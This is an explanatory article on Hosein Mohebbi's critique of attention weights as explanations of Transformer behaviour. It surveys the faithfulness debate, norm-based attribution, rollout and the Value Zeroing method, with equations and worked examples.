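# Hosein Mohebbi on attention weights as explanations and faithful attribution

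## Hosein Mohebbi and the dispute over attention weights

Hosein Mohebbi, an interpretability researcher at Tilburg University, argues that attention weights do not faithfully show how a Transformer combines information from its input. The Transformer is the neural network architecture behind most current language models. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 in a Transformer, and researchers have often taken them to show which words a model used. Mohebbi objects that they describe only one component of a Transformer layer, and that the other components also affect how much one word contributes to another.

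Mohebbi earned a master's degree at Iran University of Science and Technology under Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, and in November 2021 began a doctorate at Tilburg under Afra Alishahi, Willem Zuidema and Grzegorz Chrupała. The doctorate is part of InDeep, a project funded by the Dutch Research Council on interpreting deep learning models for text and sound. Mohebbi expected to finish in 2025, but in June 2026 still used the title of final-year PhD candidate. From 2023 to 2025, Mohebbi also co-organized BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language.

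Most of the argument appears in two papers from 2023. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues made the argument for text models and proposed Value Zeroing as a replacement for attention weights. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues adapted measures of this kind to speech recognition. They tested them on French words such as *livre* and *livres*, which sound the same, so a model needs a nearby determiner or pronoun to spell them correctly. The speech paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. In 2024 Mohebbi and four colleagues taught a conference tutorial, *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, on methods that use features specific to the Transformer architecture. Mohebbi's website also lists work from that year on interpreting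 encoder-decoder models layer by layer, on how language models prioritize grammatical cues, and on separating textual from acoustic information in speech models.

### Inside a Transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Mohebbi's 2023 text experiments use encoder models, in which every token can draw on every other token in the input. The best-known encoder model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its standard version has 12 layers.

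Each layer begins with self-attention. From the incoming vector $x_i$ of token $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, using a separate learned transformation for each. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The product $q_i k_j^\top$ is large when query and key match well, and $\sqrt{d}$ is a scaling factor. The softmax function turns the matches into positive numbers that sum to one. The result, $\alpha_{i,j}$, is the attention weight: the share that token $i$'s query-key match gives to token $j$'s value vector. The layer uses these shares to add up the value vectors:

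$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

If the attention weight from *livres* to the determiner *les* is 0.6, the value vector of *les* is multiplied by 0.6 and added to the sum for *livres*. The value vectors are not used to compute the weights.

BERT performs this calculation 12 times in parallel in every layer, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned transformations. An output projection, another learned transformation, combines the heads' results into one vector. The residual connection adds the token's incoming vector $x_i$ back to it, so the token keeps its earlier representation. Layer normalization (LN) then rescales the total to a standard mean and spread and applies a learned scale and shift. Writing $z_i$ now for the combined output of all heads after the projection, the first half of the layer ends with

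$$z'_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i + x_i)$$

The second half is a feed-forward network (FFN), which transforms each token's vector separately, followed by another residual connection and another normalization:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{FFN}(z'_i) + z'_i)$$

The vector $\tilde{x}_i$ is what the next layer receives.

Context mixing is the process by which a token's representation takes in information from other tokens at a layer. Describing it requires a score for every pair of tokens at every layer, such as how much the vector for *livres* depends on *les* as it leaves layer 5. Attributing a prediction to the input is a different task, which requires one score per input token for how much that token influenced the model's final answer. A token can contribute heavily to its neighbours in one layer without affecting the answer, if later layers don't use what it contributed. Mohebbi wants the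 full table of pairs, on the grounds that Transformers are built for pairwise interaction and a single row of highlighted words leaves it out.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether attention weights "explain" anything depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Researchers had often conflated the two. In one of their examples, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it has legal consequences.

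Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges should have no part in testing faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor should a test rely on human-provided correct answers, because a faithful method must also account for the model's errors. They expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information. They therefore ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and do not think a single counterexample is enough to reject it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

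### The dispute since 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, meaning that they show why the model made them. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state at each position. A single attention layer on top averages the hidden states into one vector, which the model uses to make its prediction. They did not test Transformers. The tasks were text classification, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

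Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. One comparison measure was the gradient, which captures how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input word. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and around 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same, and the difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted *waste* and the substitute weights highlighted *was*,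 but the prediction was the same.

There were exceptions. When a model correctly detected diabetes from hospital notes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, agreement with gradients was also much higher, about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. They suspected that the LSTM's hidden states caused the lower agreement. Each state can carry information from the whole text, so a weight on the position of *waste* may also reflect other words.

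Mohebbi accepts relying on attention weights in recurrent models, where attention is a weighted average over hidden states, and thinks the problem lies in Transformers. But Jain and Wallace got their negative results from recurrent models, which fits a little awkwardly with that position. The two views are compatible if the weights correctly describe how an LSTM's hidden states combine but fail to identify the words behind a prediction. This is an inference that Mohebbi does not spell out. If it is right, the 2019 experiments support Mohebbi's position less than the paper's title suggests, and a claim about context mixing inside a Transformer needs separate evidence.

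Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and altered them separately for each text, so no trained model had ever produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not refute the first, and that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many different weightings will give the same result.

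Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests, also on LSTM classifiers. First, they set all the attention weights to be equal. This barely lowered performance on two news datasets (on one, the F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so they dropped both, because attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. Second, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary with the starting point alone. On the diabetes data, the weights varied a good deal for patients without the diagnosis. Third, they imposed the trained LSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. Fourth, they trained whole models to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible, and imposed those adversarial weights on the simpler network too.

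| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1, where 1 is best. The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights that network learned itself, and the adversarial weights did much worse except on the anemia data. Trained attention therefore carries information about which words matter. But there were adversarial models that predicted as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make anyone looking for the "one, true, faithful interpretation" of a model cautious, but that it doesn't undermine work that uses attention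 for plausible explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions, neither of which is obviously true. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so very different explanations for the same decision count against a method. Wiegreffe and Pinter assumed that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, so they insisted on training a complete rival model.

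In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the papers that built on the two from 2019, considering both faithful and plausible explanation, but ran no experiments. The findings vary with the task. When a model classifies a single text, attention seems to act as little more than a gate, while in translation or inference, altering the learned weights substantially worsens performance. Few of the studies covered models with many attention heads, such as Transformers. The survey also weakens a point on which both 2019 papers agreed. Later work found that established explanation methods agree only slightly with one another, so disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention.

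Bibal and colleagues left open how to evaluate faithfulness. For faithful explanations, they saw most promise in "effective attention", the part of the weights that affects the output. That line of work leads to the norm-based measures Mohebbi later tested. Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection by Grimsley and colleagues that is close to Mohebbi's. Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their link to the output from the rest of the model. Researchers have since taken up the question for speech models, in papers such as *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), which cites both of Mohebbi's 2023 papers.

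### Mohebbi's earlier work with attribution scores

Mohebbi had taken a side in the dispute before 2023, mostly by using methods other than attention weights. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, warned that raw attention weights can mislead and used gradients instead. They averaged BERT's token vectors at a given layer, trained a small classifier to read a property such as verb tense from the average, and multiplied the classifier's gradient by each token's vector to find which tokens the classifier relied on. Word endings such as *-ed* and *-s* carried much of the information about tense, and in the higher layers full stops and end markers carried information about sentence length. The method locates information in a token's vector but does not trace which other tokens that information came from,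 which is the question of context mixing.

A year later, the same three researchers used attribution scores to make BERT faster (Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar, 2022). *AdapLeR* discards unimportant tokens as they pass through the layers. Earlier systems had chosen which tokens to discard by attention weight. AdapLeR instead adds a small predictor to each layer and trains it to imitate gradient-based scores, because computing real gradients at inference time would cancel the gain in speed. The model keeps a token if its predicted score exceeds a threshold learned for each layer. On one topic classification dataset it ran 22 times faster, with accuracy falling from 99.3% to 98.9%, but on film review sentences it ran only about 1.5 times faster.

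To show that their scores beat attention, Modarressi and colleagues compared the selected tokens with passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, and found fewer false positives. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, this is evidence of plausibility but doesn't test faithfulness. Modarressi and colleagues also described raw attention weights as faithful to the local mixture of information in each layer, but criticized them for not showing how information flows through the whole model. A year later, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi withdrew the concession about single layers, because the weights leave out components that change the mixture before the layer produces its output.

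## What attention weights leave out

The equations for a Transformer layer show that attention weights are an incomplete record of context mixing, because they leave out the value vectors, residual connections, layer normalization and feed-forward network. To tell whether the weights are also misleading, researchers have to measure how much these other components change each token's contribution.

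### From recurrent networks to Transformers

Mohebbi accepts attention weights as explanations in recurrent networks, which makes sense because the classifier there works directly from the weighted average of hidden states. A hidden state with a weight of 0.6 makes up 60% of that average. This view is slightly generous, because hidden states can differ in length, and a long one with a small weight may count for more than a short one with a large weight. In a Transformer, the rest of the layer changes the weighted average before the next layer receives it.

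Mohebbi also cites evidence that the weights concentrate on uninformative tokens. BERT adds a special token at the start of its input and a separator token at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that these tokens, along with full stops and commas, receive very large weights. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this makes the weights implausible to people but doesn't show that they are unfaithful, because the weights alone can't rule out that BERT was really using its separators.

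Models can also keep much of their performance when researchers alter their attention. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all encoder models. For every attention head, they averaged the weights over many texts and made the head use that fixed average whatever the input. They then trained a small classifier on the frozen model's token vectors for each of six tasks. With every head fixed in this way, performance fell by only 8% on average, and fixing half the heads made little difference. These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, where higher is better:

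| Attention weights | Grammatical acceptability | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Inference | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Averaged over many texts | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

A model with averaged weights still mixes context, but in the same pattern for every text. Mixing stops only in the last row, where the score for named entities falls to 0.55. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and co-authors conclude from such results that other components "play an essential role in information mixing". The results don't quite support that, because attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens, and the other components can only strengthen or weaken what it has moved.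 Hassid and colleagues did show that the weights a head computes for a particular sentence often matter less than people assume.

Hassid and colleagues' evidence is also weakest for the kind of test Mohebbi uses, which asks BERT to fill in a masked word correctly in a grammatical sentence. Of their six tasks, judging grammatical acceptability suffered most when attention was held constant, and predicting masked words suffered even more than that. They think this is because the models had trained on predicting masked words and adapt badly to changes in that task. ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, lost much less. Models with better original scores also lost more than weaker ones.

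### Value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, supplied more direct evidence. Attention adds up weighted vectors, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as on its weight. Their norm-based measure scores what token $j$ contributes to token $i$ in one head as

$$\|\alpha_{i,j}\, v_j W_O\|$$

where $W_O$ is the head's part of the output projection and the double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector.

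In a made-up example, a head updating token A gives a weight of 0.8 to A itself and 0.2 to token B. After the projection, A's value vector is (0.1, 0) and B's is (0, 2). Multiplying by the weights gives (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.4), with lengths of 0.08 and 0.40. B therefore accounts for about 83% of the total length, although it received only 20% of the attention weight.

Real differences are usually smaller. In BERT, vector lengths typically vary by about 22% around a head's average, although in the most uneven head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. These differences matter most for the tokens that attract the most attention. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for start tokens, and −0.25 for full stops and commas. BERT gives these tokens large weights but tends to give them short vectors, so they contribute little. This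 is consistent with Clark and colleagues' earlier guess that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

For all other tokens, which supplied about 89% of the vectors, the correlation was only −0.06. Ignoring vector length is therefore much less misleading for ordinary words than for separators. Some bias remains, because rarer words have longer vectors. With special tokens and punctuation excluded, a word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its vector length and 0.28 with its attention weight. Raw weights will therefore tend to understate the contribution of rare words and overstate that of words like *the*. In a German-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also recovered more accurate word alignments from the norms than from the weights.

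### Residual connections and layer normalization

The 2020 measure covers attention alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended it to the rest of the layer's first half. The residual connection is easy to include, since it only adds the token's incoming vector. Layer normalization looks harder, because it divides by the spread of the total. But that spread is the same number for every contribution, so they could normalize each one separately:

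$$g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $y_j$ is the contribution of token $j$, $m(y_j)$ is the mean of its elements, $s(y)$ is the spread of the total, and $\gamma$ is the learned scale, which multiplies the vector element by element. The normalized contributions add up exactly to the output, apart from a learned shift that isn't attributed to any token.

They then divided the output into the part that comes from other tokens, $c_i$, and the part that comes from the token itself, $p_i$. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

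$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

Suppose, in the same example, that A's incoming vector is (2, 0). The residual connection adds this to A's own contribution, making it (2.08, 0), while B's contribution is still (0, 0.4). Ignoring normalization, B's share is now 0.4 divided by 2.48 (the mixing ratio), or about 16%, compared with 20% by attention weight and 83% by norm.

The average ratios for two real models change in a similar way as the calculation takes in more of the layer:

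| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, value vectors and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Less than a fifth of an updated token comes from other tokens when the other components are included, compared with almost all of it when only the attention weights are counted. This is because the vector that attention produces is much shorter than the one the residual connection adds to it. Kobayashi and colleagues relate this to BERT's training, in which most tokens are visible and BERT only has to reproduce them. For masked tokens, which BERT has to work out from their context, the share from other tokens was higher in the middle and later layers, between 19% and 30%. The share also varied with model size,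 from 37% in the smallest BERT to 15% in the large one.

Mohebbi and co-authors object that the residual dominates this ratio, and that the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. By layer 8, the "preserved" part of *livres* may include information added from *les* in layer 3.

They are right about this, but it doesn't refute the finding. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much context each layer adds to what it receives, and the answer is still "not much". The objection does rule out the further conclusion that BERT as a whole mixes little, because small additions accumulate. If each of 12 layers replaced 18.8% of a token's vector with context, only about 8% of the original would be left at the end. (That is a rough calculation that neither paper makes, and vector lengths don't really combine like percentages.)

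Mohebbi and co-authors ask instead which tokens a layer draws on when it does mix. The residual matters less for this question than for the ratio, because it adds only to a token's own share and so cannot by itself change how the other tokens rank. If the wrong context word gets the highest attention weight, the explanation must lie in the value vectors or another component.

### Combining layers with rollout

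Scores for single layers don't show how much of each input word reaches the final layer. In 2020 Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout, which combines the layers by multiplying their score matrices. If *livres* takes 30% of its content from *les* in layer 2, and *les* took 40% of its content from a third word in layer 1, then the third word contributes 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, to *livres* along that path. Rollout adds up the contributions from all such paths.

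Abnar and Zuidema applied rollout to attention weights. To allow for the residual connection, they replaced each layer's matrix of weights $A$ with

$$0.5A + 0.5I$$

where $I$ is the matrix in which every token draws only on itself. This assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls the assumption "unjustified", even though Zuidema is an author of both papers. The measurements from 2021 support the criticism. In BERT-base the assumption implies an average mixing ratio of 48.6%, and Kobayashi and colleagues found 18.8%.

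Later methods avoid the problem by having rollout multiply scores that already include the residual connection. Value Zeroing also uses rollout for its whole-model scores. But in *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object to the multiplication itself. A token's contribution is a vector with hundreds of dimensions, and the next layer may use only some of them. Rollout reduces the vector to a single number before taking the next layer into account, so it can't track which dimensions that layer uses. They criticize Value Zeroing by name for this, and improving the scores for single layers doesn't fix it.

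### The feed-forward network

Two methods from 2022 came close to covering a whole layer. *GlobEnc*, by a group that included Mohebbi's earlier co-authors Modarressi and Pilehvar, added the layer's second residual connection and second normalization to the 2021 measure. The group found that the two normalizations counteract each other, so an analysis that includes only one of them can mislead. ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues, scores a token by how close its contribution lies to the output of the layer's first half, which takes account of a vector's direction as well as its length. Both methods used rollout to combine the layers.

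Neither method included the feed-forward network, although the full title of *GlobEnc* refers to "the Whole Encoder Layer". Mohebbi and co-authors therefore considered both incomplete, since a token's vector may change a great deal in this second half of the layer. They also pointed out that the feed-forward network contains most of a layer's parameters.

The feed-forward network processes each token separately, but it can still affect mixing because by this stage each token's vector is a sum of contributions from many tokens. The network can strengthen some of these contributions and weaken others. Its effect on each one is hard to measure because its activation function is not linear. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero. If token A contributes 3 and token B contributes −2, the total is 1 and ReLU leaves it at 1. Applying ReLU to the contributions separately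 gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so there is no obvious way to divide the real output between the two tokens.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients. This technique increases all the contributions together from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. In DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues multiply each contribution by the ratio of the function's output to its input. For a function $f$ with $f(0)=0$, the two rules turn out to be the same:

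$$\text{share of token } j = y_j \cdot \frac{f\left(\sum_k y_k\right)}{\sum_k y_k}$$

In the example, A gets 3 and B gets −2, which add up to the correct output of 1. Other divisions would also add up to 1, so this one is partly a convention. Modarressi and colleagues say they chose it for its simplicity. DecompX then keeps each input token's contribution as a separate vector through every layer and into the final classifier. The result shows whether a token counted for or against a particular answer, which a vector's length cannot show.

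The 2023 measurements only partly support Mohebbi's point about the feed-forward network. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the table of token-to-token contributions before and after each component in BERT, GPT-2 and several other models. The feed-forward network changed the table, for example by strengthening links between pieces of the same word and between the words of a fixed expression. The next residual connection and normalization undid much of the change. In most layers the residual vector was more than twice as long as the network's output, and the normalization shrank the few dimensions in which the network had its effect.

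A component's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it affects mixing. At least by a norm-based measure, leaving out the feed-forward network seems to matter less than leaving out the value vectors or the first residual connection. Raw attention weights are still inadequate because they omit all three, but this result weakens the case for preferring one of the newer measures just because it covers every component.

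### What attention weights can still supply

Mohebbi still computes attention weights. In the 2024 tutorial, Mohebbi and colleagues presented them as "a straightforward starting point" for measuring context mixing, then discussed their limitations. In the teaching notebook *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2025), Mohebbi plots them next to Value Zeroing scores and repeats that Value Zeroing covers all the components of a layer.

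Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights considerably more successfully to identify which parts of a text influenced a language model's response, meaning that the response would become less probable without them. Removing parts of the text and rerunning the model measures this influence directly, but takes dozens of runs for each response. Averaging the weights of all heads takes little computation, but it works for some models and badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. Their method, AT2, instead learns how much to rely on each head. They removed random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of attention weights predicted the effects on the response's probability.

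AT2 then performed about as well as methods that remove parts of every new text, and it took less than half as long as a single run of the model. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One attention head put its weight on the lengths of his three field goals, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while others attended to apparently unrelated words.

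Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with Mohebbi's claim about raw weights. They too find plain averages of the weights unreliable, and their coefficients come from removing text, which is evidence from outside the attention mechanism. They are also explaining a model's response, while Mohebbi's claim is about mixing inside a layer. Their results do count against the stronger view that attention weights contain nothing useful about influence, but Mohebbi's argument doesn't depend on that view.

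*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* examines a different kind of attention, cross-attention, which links each word a speech recognition model's decoder writes to the encoder's representation of the audio. Developers use it to work out when each word was spoken. The researchers compared its weights with scores obtained by masking parts of the audio 20,000 times and recording how the model's predictions changed. Averaged over layers, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63. Some of the mismatch between weights and scores arises because the encoder combines information from different parts of the audio before cross-attention uses it. When the researchers masked the encoder's output instead, the correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75.

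They read these correlations as percentages and conclude that cross-attention captures about half of what is relevant in the input. But the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common is the square of their correlation. Here that is about 27% to 57% for the encoder's output and 24% to 40% for the audio, so "half" is too high for the audio.

The researchers got a better result from a more direct test, in which they deleted the stretches of audio that each method ranked highest and measured how much the transcription deteriorated. Cross-attention scored 41.2, against 52.9 for masking scores at the same time resolution and 91.3 for masking scores that also distinguished sound frequencies. For the smallest model, masking took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the same test set and extracting the attention weights took about two and a half minutes.

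## Measuring influence by zeroing value vectors

In Value Zeroing, the researcher runs the layer again with one token's value vector set to zero and measures how much another token's output changes. Unlike norm-based measures, this method needs no rule for dividing the output of the feed-forward network between tokens.

### The procedure

To score how much *livres* depends on *les* in layer 5 of a model, a researcher would:

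1. Run the model on the whole sentence and save every token's vector as it enters and leaves layer 5.
2. Run layer 5 again on the same incoming vectors, with the same queries, keys and attention weights, but set the value vector of *les* to zero in every attention head.
3. Compare the new output vector for *livres* with the saved one.

The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

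Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's original output for token $i$ (*livres*), and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output when the value vector of token $j$ (*les*) is set to zero. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, and is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Because the comparison uses the output of the whole layer, the score reflects the residual connections, layer normalization and feed-forward network as well as attention.

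Repeating this for every token fills a matrix with a score for each pair of tokens. One rerun with *les* zeroed gives the scores for all the other tokens, so a 20-token sentence needs 20 reruns of each layer, about as much work as running the whole model 20 more times. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the method as computationally heavy, which matters most for long texts.

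In the code for the 2025 teaching notebook, Mohebbi starts each layer from the unchanged vectors from the original run, so zeroing a value vector in layer 5 has no effect on layer 6. The code also divides each row of the matrix by its total, so the scores for *livres* show which tokens influenced it most, but not how much the context influenced it overall.

### Why the token stays in the input

Mohebbi rejects the simpler test of deleting *les* and seeing what changes, because a layer computes queries, keys and value vectors from the same incoming vectors. Deleting *les* therefore removes its key too, and the softmax then divides the token's share of the attention among the remaining tokens.

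In the two-token example, a head updating token A gave a weight of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Deleting B raises A's weight to 1 and A's contribution from 0.08 to 0.10, so the measured change includes both the loss of B and the increase in A's contribution. Value Zeroing keeps the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 but replaces B's value vector with zeros. Mohebbi writes that after a deletion, "we won't analyze the same model anymore". That is a little too strong, since the model's parameters haven't changed. Deletion is a reasonable way to find out what the model would do without a word, but it doesn't work well for finding out how the model combined the words it had.

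Mohebbi illustrates the danger with a short film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." In Mohebbi's account, the model attends mostly to *great* when it classifies the review as positive. Replacing *great* with a mask doesn't lower the model's confidence, because its attention shifts to *liked*, which is enough to support the same answer. Someone who saw only the unchanged confidence might wrongly conclude that an explanation highlighting *great* was unfaithful.

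The sentence comes from *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to illustrate a different problem and reports no confidence scores or attention weights for it. The paper improves a test that masks supposedly important words throughout a dataset, retrains the model and checks whether its performance falls. If *liked* remains in the data, the retrained model can rely on it, and a faithful explanation will look unfaithful. The paper therefore recalculates importance after each round of masking, so that *liked* would be masked next. Its classifiers were LSTMs, so the example illustrates Mohebbi's concern but isn't evidence that attention shifts this way in a Transformer.

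### General-purpose and Transformer-specific methods

Zeroing value vectors while keeping the attention weights fixed only works on models that have attention weights. In the 2024 tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, Mohebbi and colleagues argued more broadly that researchers should design methods around the architecture they are studying. Researchers had carried over general-purpose methods from earlier networks, such as removing parts of the input, computing gradients, and training small classifiers on a model's vectors. These methods often disagree with one another, and their results are unstable across domains. As alternatives, the tutorial offered measures of context mixing and circuit analysis, which looks for the small subnetwork that performs a particular task.

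If general-purpose methods disagree about the same question, some of them must be wrong, but that doesn't make the Transformer-specific ones right. Those disagree too, as the criticism of Value Zeroing in *DecompX* shows. General-purpose methods can also be used to compare a Transformer with a different kind of network, and removing a word from the input directly measures its effect on the answer. The distinction between the two kinds of method isn't sharp either. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, class Value Zeroing as a perturbation method, alongside the general-purpose method LIME. It is specific to Transformers because of where it intervenes.

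Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of method. They used eight attribution methods to get scores from two translation models, then built each set of scores into the attention mechanism of a new student model. They reasoned that better explanations should help the student more. With scores from the first model, Marian-MT, the most helpful methods were attention weights, Value Zeroing and a gradient method applied to the encoder's last layer. With scores from the larger mBART, Value Zeroing was best in every case. For French to English, it raised the student's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from about 27 to 63.0. Attention weights raised it to 59.7, and the weakest gradient method barely raised it.

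The gains are this large partly because Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the scores using the correct translation, which gave the student information about the answer. They treat the results only as a ranking of methods. Inserting the scores into an attention mechanism may also favour scores that resemble attention weights. The ranking gives some support to Transformer-specific methods, although one of the three strongest for Marian-MT was a general-purpose gradient method applied to a different layer.

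### Distances and angles

Value Zeroing is closer to the norm-based measures than its procedure suggests. Suppose the two-token layer has one head and a residual connection but no normalization or feed-forward network, and A's incoming vector is shortened from (2, 0) to (1, 0). Attention contributes (0.08, 0) from A and (0, 0.4) from B. Adding these to A's incoming vector gives an output of (1.08, 0.4) for A.

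| Value vector set to zero | New output for A | Euclidean distance from original | Cosine distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| B | (1.08, 0) | 0.40 | 0.062 |

The Euclidean distances are exactly the norm-based scores. In this reduced layer the output is a plain sum, and zeroing a value vector removes one term from it:

$$\|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\| = \|\alpha_{i,j}\, v_j W_O\|$$

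Any difference between Value Zeroing and the 2020 norm-based measure must therefore come from the omitted components or from the choice of cosine distance. (This derivation is not in Mohebbi's papers.)

The choice of distance matters a lot. B's score is five times A's by Euclidean distance, but nearly 190 times by cosine distance. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so doubling a small contribution roughly quadruples its score. A's contribution also points in the same direction as the residual, so it mostly lengthens the output without turning it. If B contributed nothing, A's score would be zero, however much A contributed.

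In an appendix to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and co-authors reply that other distance measures showed the same pattern. Geometry gives a reason to expect this for models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Each layer ends with a normalization, which gives all the outputs the same length before it applies a learned scale and shift. For vectors of equal length, the squared Euclidean distance is a fixed multiple of the cosine distance, so both rank the tokens the same way. The learned scale and shift make this only approximately true.

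GPT-2 and the speech model Whisper normalize at the start of each sublayer instead. Their layers' output vectors can differ in length, so the agreement Mohebbi and co-authors found may not extend to them.

### An example from RoBERTa

Mohebbi's favourite illustration uses RoBERTa and the sentence "Either you win the game or you [mask] the game", in which the model must predict the masked word. In the first two layers, most tokens draw on their immediate neighbours, though *either* and *or* also exchange information. In layers 4 to 7, the scores link matching words in the two halves of the sentence: *you* with *you*, *the* with *the*, *game* with *game*, and *win* with the masked word. In layers 9 to 11, tokens throughout the sentence draw heavily on *win* and *or*. In the last layer, each token has a high score only for itself, and there is hardly any mixing.

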